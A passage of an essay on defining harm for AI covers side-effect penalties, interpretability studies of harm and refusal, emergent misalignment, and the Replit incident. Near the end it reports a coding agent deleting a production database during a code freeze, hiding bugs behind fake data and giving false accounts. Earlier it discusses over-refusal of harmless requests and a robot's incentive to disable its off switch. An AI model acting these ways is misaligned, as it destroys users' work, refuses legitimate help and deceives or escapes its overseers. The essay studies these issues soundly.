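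The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list everything it might spoil. This is an example of Russell's point about the variables that an objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty for side effects, meaning changes that the task did not call for. They thought one might work because people usually arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. With such a penalty, a robot could learn to avoid breaking the vase without any information about what vases are for.

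The simplest penalty would measure how far the room has moved from its initial state. But a robot with this penalty would also resist changes made by people, and its behaviour would depend on how the designer described the room. If the description includes the angle of each fan blade, a spinning fan counts as a large and constant change. Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, measured in bits of information. A button that cuts the power to a million houses then counts for only one bit, since the robot can only press it or not. This penalty could also encourage the robot to smash the vase today, because doing so reduces its influence by removing its power to smash the vase tomorrow.

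### Counting lost states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a better measure. They treat the simulated room as a set *S* of states, each of which is a complete description of the room at one moment. The penalty is the average, over all states, of how much harder each has become to reach:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(now; *s*), 0)

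Here *R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the robot can get from state *x* to state *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it cannot. The baseline is the state the room would otherwise have been in. Because of the "max", states that have become easier to reach do not count. The designer multiplies *d* by a weight *b* and subtracts the result from the robot's reward.

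Suppose the robot can stand in 50 places and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 100 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 100. Once it breaks, the 50 states with a whole vase are gone for good, so *d* is 50/100, or 0.5. The detour takes two extra steps, and each step costs 1 point. The robot therefore compares a penalty of 0.5*b* with a cost of 2, and goes round the vase only if *b* is greater than 4. (This assumes that the robot pays for the breakage once and not at every later step, which depends on the baseline.)

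This calculation is not specific to vases and would protect a socket or a window equally well. It also distinguishes small losses from large ones, unlike older methods, which checked only whether the robot could return to its starting state. Under those methods, once a robot had broken one vase, breaking another ninety-nine added no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried both approaches on a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. The robot has to push a crate out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays permanently, or to one side. It cannot restore the starting state after either push, so the older penalty was the same for both, and the robot took the shorter route, which put the crate in the corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the crate to the side.

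One weakness of the measure is that it only counts states, so it penalizes breaking an egg as much as breaking an heirloom vase. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and Krakovna and colleagues expect the large reward for the omelette to outweigh the penalty, whereas the small gain from a shortcut that breaks a vase would not.

It can even lower the penalty for breaking the vase. If the room also contains three eggs, each whole or broken, the eggs and the vase have 16 possible combinations. Breaking the first egg puts half of all states out of reach, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Breaking the vase after that rules out only a sixteenth. With *b* at 5, a robot in a room without eggs would go round the vase, but a robot that has just made an omelette with all three eggs would walk through it, because the penalty is about 0.3 points and the detour still loses 2. To protect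 the vase, the designer would have to raise *b* above 32.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, and the robot could learn these weights from human feedback. That would help, but the weights would then contain the information that the vase matters more than the eggs. Their experiments already relied on some human judgement. The researchers tried eight values of *b* in each environment and kept the one with the best performance score, which the robot never saw and which reflected what the designers wanted.

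The formula also measures only which states the robot can reach. Suppose the robot locks the owner out of her flat and keeps the key. It can unlock the door at any time, so in the simplest version every state is still reachable and the penalty is zero, even though the owner can't use her home until the robot opens the door.

### What would have happened anyway

Choosing a baseline proved surprisingly difficult. Krakovna and colleagues first consider using the robot's starting state. They imagine a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so a robot with this baseline takes the dish off the belt before it reaches him.

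A second baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had never acted. With this baseline, the robot leaves the customer alone, because he would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the belt is carrying a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot gets 50 points for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so every moment it stays whole counts as a deviation. In the experiments, robots that were penalized for moving the vase took it off the belt, collected the 50 points and put it back to be smashed. A medical robot with the same baseline might revive a patient and then have a reason to undo the treatment.

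The last option is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is then penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing a rescue. This baseline worked well in both the sushi and vase tests, but it can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the robot does next, so the break is already part of the baseline when the vase lands, and the robot isn't penalized for it. Designers address this by having the robot simulate what would follow from each action.

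*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later showed that even that is not always enough. In its example, a robot opens the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The robot receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the robot has no incentive to close the door. In a similar example from the 2018 paper, a robot is driving a car along a winding road. The car would crash if the robot did nothing, so the robot receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

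Most people would find these cases easy. The robot should close the door because the vase was safe until the robot opened it, and the coffee matters because nobody was going to let the car crash. Both reasons depend on how the situation came about and what people expected to happen next. A fixed rule for calculating the baseline accounts for these things only in the situations its designer had in mind.

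### Random goals and future tasks

A related method, attainable utility preservation, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. They give the robot some extra goals, which it does not pursue, and penalise each action according to how much it changes the robot's ability to achieve them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the highest total score the robot could expect on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The action "nothing" means doing nothing.

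The extra goals can be random. A crate stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, so the loss can be measured even with randomly chosen goals. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals but found that five were enough. They conclude that a robot that stays able to do many arbitrary things will usually stay able to do what its designers really want, even if nobody has told it what that is.

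The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalises gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted to stop a robot from disabling its off switch. A robot that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch would increase its abilities, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In five small tests, the full method produced the best behaviour every time. Relative reachability did so in three, failing the tests with the off switch and the rescued vase, though Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five if it used the full method's baseline and also penalised gains. The drawback of penalising gains is that the method would also penalise a robot for repairing a broken lift.

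Neither method explains why a side effect is bad. In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may want the robot to do something else in the same room later. A robot that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it. This comes much closer to the idea that damage means the loss of something useful. But the researchers had no list of what people would want, so they treated every possible state of the room as an equally likely future task, which gave shards on the carpet as much weight as a whole vase on the table.

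In small puzzles, the robot caused no side effects when it could calculate the penalty exactly. But the exact calculation ran out of memory on the hardest puzzle, which had only three boxes and three coins. On that puzzle, a robot that estimated the penalty with a neural network caused about one side effect per attempt.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes a stronger claim, that an agent must understand the value of everything around it, relative to the importance of its task, to avoid bad side effects. Knocking over a vase is acceptable if it saves a life, but knocking over an inhabited building is not. The claim is too strong in general, because a robot with random goals in the simulated rooms can spare a crate without understanding its value. But the designers of those rooms had already decided which objects existed and which changes to them counted as different states.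 If a robot's penalty were based on a description of bricks and columns, it would be the same for a lawful demolition as for a bombing.

By 2026, researchers were adapting these ideas to language models, whose possible states nobody could list in full. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace Turner's extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. They still compare each action with a cautious default. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as a forerunner of its work on training small models to use tools. None of the models trained in that work learned to ask for clarification when a task left the contact ambiguous. Reachability would help little here, because a message sent to the wrong person may leave every file and setting just as a message to the right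 person would.

### Patients who would have lived

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation do not refer to anybody who is worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start with the victim. They take over a definition that many philosophers accept, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. To turn this into a number, they compare what happened to her with what would have happened under some default action, and count only the shortfall:

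*h* = Σ *P*(*y*′) × max(0, *U*(*y*′) − *U*(*y*))

In this formula, *y* is what actually happened, and *U* measures how good an outcome is for her. The sum covers every outcome *y*′ that the default might have led to, and *P*(*y*′) is the probability of that outcome, given what is known about her and about what happened.

Suppose that half of all patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but half of the people B kills would have survived without treatment.

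| Out of 100 patients | Survive | Live, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment A | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment B | 80 | 40 | 10 |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. Richens and colleagues get the same figures for these treatments, which they call 1 and 2. Each treatment saves a net 30 people, so an agent that considers only survival has no reason to prefer either one, whereas doctors would choose A. If the agent subtracts even a small multiple of the expected harm from its score, it will choose A too.

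Penalising harm does more than make an agent timid. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to look after an $80 investment. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return for certain. An assistant that cares only about the average return multiplies the stake by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. One that dislikes risk never makes the clever trade, and may reduce or cancel her investment, because it treats the ups and downs of the market as its own doing. One that penalises harm never leaves her worse off on average than if it had done nothing, and it makes the clever trade if the penalty is high enough.

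They also applied the method to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using data from clinical trials. They defined harm as symptoms worse than the patient would have had without the drug. Compared with the most effective dose, a slightly lower one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

A designer might hope to get the same result more simply by scoring a death after treatment B as worse than a death after treatment A. Richens and colleagues prove that such shortcuts cannot work in general. If a score depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, then under fairly mild conditions there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that could make an agent using that score cause needless harm, even if its developers retrain the agent. For example, a contaminated batch of A might start killing patients while a new version of B stops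 doing so, and the old scores would still favour A. The theorem doesn't show that such changes are common, but it does show that harm depends on why an outcome occurred, and that a system could predict survival perfectly, as the orbit model predicted positions, and still fail to detect harm.

### Two drugs and a missing mechanism

Nobody can observe the number in the last column of the table, because no trial can record what happens to the same patient both with and without the treatment. The figure of 10 deaths is based on the assumption that B kills people regardless of whether they would have recovered. If B killed only patients who were going to die anyway, it would do no harm, and if it killed only those who were going to recover, it would harm 20 in every 100. The survival figures for A are consistent with the same range of harm, from 0 to 20. We know that A harms nobody only because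 the example specifies that when A fails, the disease runs its normal course.

A system that estimates harm therefore needs a causal model, an account of what causes what. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains why a system that generates realistic futures may not have one. Such a system could produce one realistic future in which a patient takes a drug and another in which she does not. But if she also has a stronger heart in the second, comparing the two does not show the drug's effect.

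The default action matters just as much. Richens and colleagues say it might be a placebo in a drug trial, or standard care when judging whether a doctor was negligent. Suppose the default is B because a hospital has been giving it to everyone, and the hospital now switches to A. If the two drugs work independently, 16 in every 100 patients will die on A but would have lived on B, so A now counts as harmful even though the drug itself never kills anyone. This is reasonable if the hospital owed its patients B, but the formula does not determine what the hospital owed them.

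Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a further problem when there are more than two options. In their invented example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill:

- With no treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the others stay as they are.
- Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly drug-resistant infection.
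- Weak antibiotics cure one patient in six, without side effects, and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to whichever option helped more people than it harmed could go from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to nothing.

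Sawant and Stensrud are right that counting victims is a poor way to rank treatments, but this weakens the proposal by Richens and colleagues less than it seems to. Sawant and Stensrud's main definition counts how many people are worse off and ignores by how much, whereas the formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss. An agent that keeps the same default throughout also gives each treatment a single score, so its rankings cannot be circular. Circular rankings arise when the default changes from one comparison to the next.

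Sawant and Stensrud would prefer to call a treatment harmful only if its average result is worse than that of standard care. On that definition, treatment B is not harmful, because it saves as many people as A, so we would lose the distinction that counterfactual harm was meant to capture. Somebody would also have to decide how many points each outcome is worth, including how much worse a resistant infection is than a latent one, and the ranking of treatments would depend on that decision. Sawant and Stensrud give two scales that put the six possible outcomes in the same order, from death to a complete cure. On one, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last, and on the other the order of the treatments is exactly reversed.

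### What the formulas borrow

Each definition gets its results with the help of information that somebody supplies from outside.

| Definition | Baseline | Causal model | Measure of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Usually what follows if the robot does nothing | Which states the robot can reach from which | Every state counts equally, unless someone adds weights |
| Attainable utility preservation | What follows if the robot does nothing at that moment | How each action affects the extra goals | The extra goals, whether random or chosen |
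| Counterfactual harm | A default action, such as giving a placebo | How the treatment and the disease produce each outcome | What the patient prefers |

These formulas largely contain the explanatory context of destruction under other names. A baseline and a causal model together show what people would have had otherwise and what that depended on, and a measure of value shows what they have lost. Only the agent's purpose is missing, and the formulas don't need it because accidents can destroy things too. Where researchers left out part of the context, their robots smashed rescued vases. So the attempt to define damage without explanations supports the first premise of the argument about destruction, that the concept applies only within explanations.

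These formulas don't refute the second premise either, that having the concept of destruction requires being able to use such explanations, because a robot that follows one of them does not have the concept. But the robot can still avoid much damage, so a machine may be reasonably safe without understanding destruction if its designers have worked out for it what counts as destruction. They can do this fully in a simulated room, where they choose every object, and partly in a hospital, using trial data and an agreed standard of care.

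This is much harder for an agent working in homes and offices its designers have never seen. Nobody has told it which vases the owner could replace for a few pounds, or what she planned to do with the others. The agent has to work out the baseline, the consequences and the value for itself, and its mistakes can go unnoticed because it calculates harm from its own picture of the situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's expected harm relative to the AI's internal model. If that model leaves out the vase's connection to the owner's grandmother, the agent can break the vase and correctly report that it expected to do no harm. An agent that reliably filled in such gaps would have most of what the second premise requires.

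## How language models represent harm

A language model learns about harm from human writing and from later training to refuse harmful requests. What it learns is stored in billions of numerical parameters, not in a formula that someone wrote. If those parameters contain something like the concept of harm, the model might be able to work out for itself what people would lose and how much it would matter to them. Researchers have started to look for such a concept inside models.

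### Directions

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank lets her watch the calculation. She points to one neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, means. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself.

Researchers who study language models often have the same trouble with single neurons, so they look for patterns across many of them. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of several thousand numbers. Researchers collect these lists for a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other:

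*v* = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Researchers call *v* a direction because a list of numbers works like a position in space, and *v* points from the harmless requests towards the harmful ones. They can then measure how far along *v* any new request lies.

If harmful requests lie further along a direction in a model than harmless ones, that is only a correlation, and such correlations are easy to find. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction for pain and tried the same method on word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to appear near each other. Even with these, a sentence about pain would score higher than another sentence 84 to 88% of the time, though word embeddings cannot use this difference. A model might also contain a direction without using it, as a network can encode the force on a planet without using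 it for a new task.

Researchers therefore also add the direction to a model's internal activity while it is running (called steering), or remove it, to see whether the model's behavior changes. Any such change might disturb the model, so careful researchers also test random directions of the same size.

### Recognising harm and refusing to help

A model that refuses harmful requests may have learned only which requests to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's internal activity at the end of the user's request and again a few tokens later, just before the reply began.

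The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a stock market trading strategy. At the end of the request, the models' internal representations of harmless requests they would wrongly refuse were mostly similar to those of other harmless requests, and the representations of harmful requests they would wrongly accept were mostly similar to those of other harmful ones. A few tokens later, the representations were instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

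Zhao and colleagues extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along either could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction led to refusals of 94% of these requests and the refusal direction 100%, though the harmfulness direction had much less effect on the other two models. Counting refusals could not show whether the two directions did different things, so the researchers followed a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

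This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the direction changes the model's judgement about harm even when the model expresses that judgement as the opposite of a refusal. When Zhao and colleagues trained the models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness readings for those requests hardly changed, which gives some support to the no-concern argument. The models still registered the harm, in the limited sense that their activity lay on the harmful side of a line, but helped anyway, rather like Bensinger's genie.

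These were small models, and Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof. The readings identified 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. Harmful requests that a model accepts are presumably less blatant than those it refuses, so the readings may be least reliable for the requests that people most need to detect.

### Explaining harm and producing it

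Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, examined models' weights, the parameters set by training, rather than their activity. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they looked for weights that mattered for harmful responses but not much for ordinary tasks. Disabling these weights made the models far less able to produce harmful responses, even when their refusals were bypassed. The weights made up 0.0005 to 0.001% of the total, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000 in a model with 14 billion. The models kept most of their other abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused too often.

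The weights that Orgad and colleagues identified using one type of harm also mattered for others. Disabling the weights identified using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Disabling a similar number of random weights did not have the same effect. The sets for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but hardly any of the weights mattered for answering trivia questions.

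The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues found that the models used largely different weights to produce harmful text, refuse requests, explain harm and detect it. This makes it more plausible that a system could be good at causing harm and bad at recognising it, which is a premise of the no-recognition argument.

The shared mechanism is weaker evidence for a general concept of harm. It was much more distinct in models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Across saved versions of one model, OLMo 3, it emerged gradually, especially once developers began training the model to prefer acceptable responses to unacceptable ones. Models may therefore use the same weights for malware and hate speech partly because developers trained them to refuse both. The altered models also refused harmless questions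 about financial advice more often, which suggests that the mechanism corresponds more closely to what models refuse than to what hurts people.

Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful responses. The weights are not the whole mechanism, because a model left with only those weights stops working.

### The pain axis

Tagliabue and colleagues define pain broadly enough to include grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. They wrote 200 sentences, half about painful situations and half about other things, such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They found a direction that separated the two halves in each of the 25 models they tested. The models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and all were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and examine their insides.

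The researchers then measured this "pain axis" in 420 short conversations, on a scale where 0 was each model's average. Conversations in which the user insulted, threatened or repeatedly rejected the model scored +0.43, neutral ones −0.35, and ones in which the user was suffering −0.60. Conversations with users in physical pain, such as from a broken arm, scored lowest (−1.43). Directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern, with higher scores when the user was suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the axis tracks harm to the model, but acknowledge that it may track harm to whoever is about to speak.

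Their choice task used three models from the Qwen 2.5 family. They first trained these models to stop automatically denying that they could feel pain, because the denials got in the way of the task. Each model then had to press one of two buttons. The buttons deleted nothing, and the model had only a description of what each one did. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model show how often it first chose the more harmful option:

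| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete another model's weights, or do nothing | 0% | 21% | 44% | 58% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |
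| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The choice between deleting photos and deleting spam is the most relevant to destruction, because both buttons delete the user's files and differ only in what the user would lose. The steered model chose the photos 94% of the time and the unsteered model always chose the spam, so something in the model must distinguish the two losses, or at least the words that describe them. A tester could find out which by changing the facts, for example by adding that the user has already printed every photo and wants the files gone. If the model understood the loss, it would no longer treat deleting the photos as the harmful choice.

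Steering seems to draw the model towards the harmful option whatever the question is, rather than giving it a clear preference for harm. When the researchers asked the steered model which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. The model was not trying to escape pain either. When one button offered relief with no drawback and the other did nothing, it chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. Steering did not cause general confusion, since the model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with steering and 137 without.

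The effect depended heavily on steering strength. At half the strength, most choices barely changed, and at 1.5 times the strength, they depended on which button was listed first. When the harmful buttons also promised relief, 22 of 100 random directions led to at least as many harmful choices as the pain direction. The pain axis also became active without steering when users mistreated the model, but the model never pressed the harmful button in 560 choices after such conversations.

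### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it became hostile on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised dictators and recommended crimes, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). This effect, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers depended a lot on the questions. Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

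They also trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, and most of the hostility disappeared. This resembles the example of the two blocks of flats, where the same explosive charges were used for different purposes.

Nadaf considers two explanations. The first is that the model infers from bad code what kind of author it is supposed to be, then writes as that author on every subject. The second is that training on the code changes parts of the network that also affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf tested these on a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet had any harmful training. The model processed the same replies twice, once after a description of a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Since the replies were identical, any difference in activity came from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences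 overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give less than 0.001.

When Nadaf blocked this shared component throughout the harmful training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random component of the same size changed nothing. This favours the first explanation, but not decisively, because the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf also failed to reproduce an important part of Betley's comparison. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version did so slightly more often, at 4.5 to 8.0%. The parallel with the two blocks of flats may therefore hold for only some models.

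Other researchers have found signs of a shared mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained on different harmful data, and ranks their attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Three of the top five heads were in the same places in every version. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misalignment as broad "yet uneven" across questions, which a single internal switch from good to bad would not fully explain.

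The evidence suggests that models have several representations of harm, rather than one general representation that bad training turns the wrong way. Orgad and colleagues could also reduce emergent misalignment by disabling a small set of weights, but these were not the weights behind harmful responses, and disabling the latter did not reduce it. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between types of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the others, where 1 would mean the same direction. The corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. The pain axis also hardly responds to the user's pain.

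Emergent misalignment seems to involve a general representation of a bad character more than a representation of harm. A model could write convincingly as a reckless person without representing what that person's victims lose, just as a novelist can write a believable villain without working out the harm done by every crime.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate themselves on traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst, the average rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after training on insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions, then fell to 0.19 after training on correct examples. The ratings do not show that the models understand harm, because a model writing as a villain would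 naturally call itself one. They therefore support the no-concern argument less than they appear to. They can also be falsely reassuring, since the smaller models' ratings fell after the corrective training while much of their harmful behaviour remained.

Training that makes a model misaligned may leave some of its useful representations intact. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a 70-billion-parameter model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then steered the model towards honesty, using a direction taken from the model before this training, and the rate fell to between 20.8 and 24.2%.

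### Could a model's concept of harm be alien?

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Cappelen and Dever point out that developers can give an AI system this law only if it shares the concepts of injury and harm. If its concepts are alien, developers cannot use them to state the law. Labeling a direction "harmfulness" does not show that the system has the concept of harm, because researchers chose the label to describe a batch of examples. The direction might represent something that usually goes with harm, such as whatever people condemn in newspapers.

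Cappelen and Dever think the law could still be useful even if an AI system's concepts had alien contents. They suggest looking at the facts that give a concept its content. On one well-known theory, for example, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him. If facts about human flourishing (how well people's lives go) determine the content of an AI system's concept, that concept may be close enough to our concept of harm even if no human word matches it. They would also consider why the difference between flourishing and other lives matters to us.

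Facts cited to show that something has a meaning must explain why it has that meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because of where its quartz crystals are. The position of the crystals doesn't explain why the rock would mean that and not something else. Similarly, a direction that activates for harmful requests represents harm only if some connection with people's lives explains why it is about harm.

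The description of the flourishing test is only a few sentences long, so applying the test takes some interpretation. One way to apply it is to ask whether a model's concept of harm would apply differently if the facts about people were different. If everyone could restore deleted photos instantly, deleting them would no longer count as a serious harm under a concept that depended on flourishing.

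The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found tracks harm fairly well. It separates killing the lights from killing a person, which share a verb but have very different consequences. It is also distinct from refusal, so it does not simply reflect what developers forbid. A stronger test would keep the request the same and vary the facts about who would be hurt, which Zhao and colleagues did not do.

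The mechanism for producing harmful text is a weaker candidate for an understanding of harm. Orgad and colleagues tested it on five types of request, including adult content, which need not hurt anybody, and it seems to cover whatever developers train models to refuse. The abilities to detect and explain harm are better candidates. A model that can say why a request is dangerous is at least using part of the explanatory context, and a rule against injury would need to draw on those abilities.

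Tagliabue and colleagues derived the pain axis from sentences about grief, humiliation and other ways in which human lives go badly, which is the right origin. But its scope is wrong, because the score goes up when a user insults the model and down when a user has a broken arm. A model that avoided whatever raised the score would protect itself from rude users and ignore an injured one. The study was looking for something like the model's own pain, so this is not a flaw in it. The result does show that the flourishing test has to cover whose flourishing a concept tracks, as well as where the concept came from. Whatever allowed the model to tell the family photos from the spam would be a better candidate, but the researchers did not try to locate it.

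### Learning about harm from talk

A sceptic could object that the models have merely absorbed human talk about harm. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what the early language model GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive used in its training, extracts and stores text. By the same reasoning, "harm" might mean whatever the archived pages treat as harm, regardless of the facts about human lives.

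But people also learn about most harms from talk. Few of us have lived through a famine, and we can still have the concept because what we heard goes back to people who did. The text that models learn from has a similar history. People wrote about burnt houses because houses burnt down and families lost them. If a model's concept depends on that text, it depends indirectly on those losses, so absorbing human talk is one way for facts about flourishing to give a concept its content. (Searle would still deny that the model understands any of it, and Harnad would want a connection to the senses.)

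The models have also learned more than which words go together. In the language models, harm to the model scored 1.03 higher on the pain axis than the user's suffering did, whereas in four sets of word embeddings the difference was between −0.44 and +0.30. When Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the pain score fell, although almost all the words were the same.

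The objection is stronger when how much people write about a harm doesn't match how serious it is. People write a great deal about murder and very little about damaged property registers, though a family can lose its home because of a damaged register. A model that learned about harm from text might therefore miss losses that people seldom write about. To check this, researchers would need to test models on dull requests with terrible consequences as well as alarming but harmless ones.

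In these experiments, the wording also supplied much of the information needed to recognize harm. The requests described what the user wanted, and the button mentioned photos of the user's children. An agent clearing disk space may see only a folder name. The command to delete the folder is the same whether it contains spam or the only copies of somebody's photos, so even an agent with a good concept of harm would have to look inside to tell whether deleting it would be harmful.

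## Coding agents that deleted data

Programmers often fill a test copy of an application's database with made-up records, try something out, then delete the copy and start again. The same command run on the live copy, which customers use, can ruin a company. As with the two blocks of flats, the difference is whether anybody depends on what is lost. Several people have described how coding agents, which write and run software for their users, deleted data that somebody needed.

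### Replit and the empty database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app around a database of business contacts. He used Replit, a service whose agent writes software from instructions in plain English. By 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The next day he complained that Replit was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and he then found that his database was empty.

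Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes a directive for "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". When he returned to the project, the agent told him that the system had worked when he last logged in, "but now the database appears empty", as if it had found the damage rather than caused it. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?"

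The agent answered yes. According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent said it had seen empty database queries, "panicked instead of thinking", ignored Lemkin's directive and run a destructive command. It said it had deleted records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, and that this was live data, not just a development database. It called the result "catastrophic beyond measure". When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it gave itself 95.

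It also told him that the deletion was irreversible, which was false. Lemkin reported on 19 July that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked after all. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback covers database changes. The agent may not have had this information. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the option.

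Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also considers "production" an overstatement for what it regards as a pet project. Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but accounts differ on what the warnings were about. SaaStr connects them with the code freeze, while in The Register's report they seem to concern the agent's repeated invention of records, including a database of 4,000 fictional people. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable.

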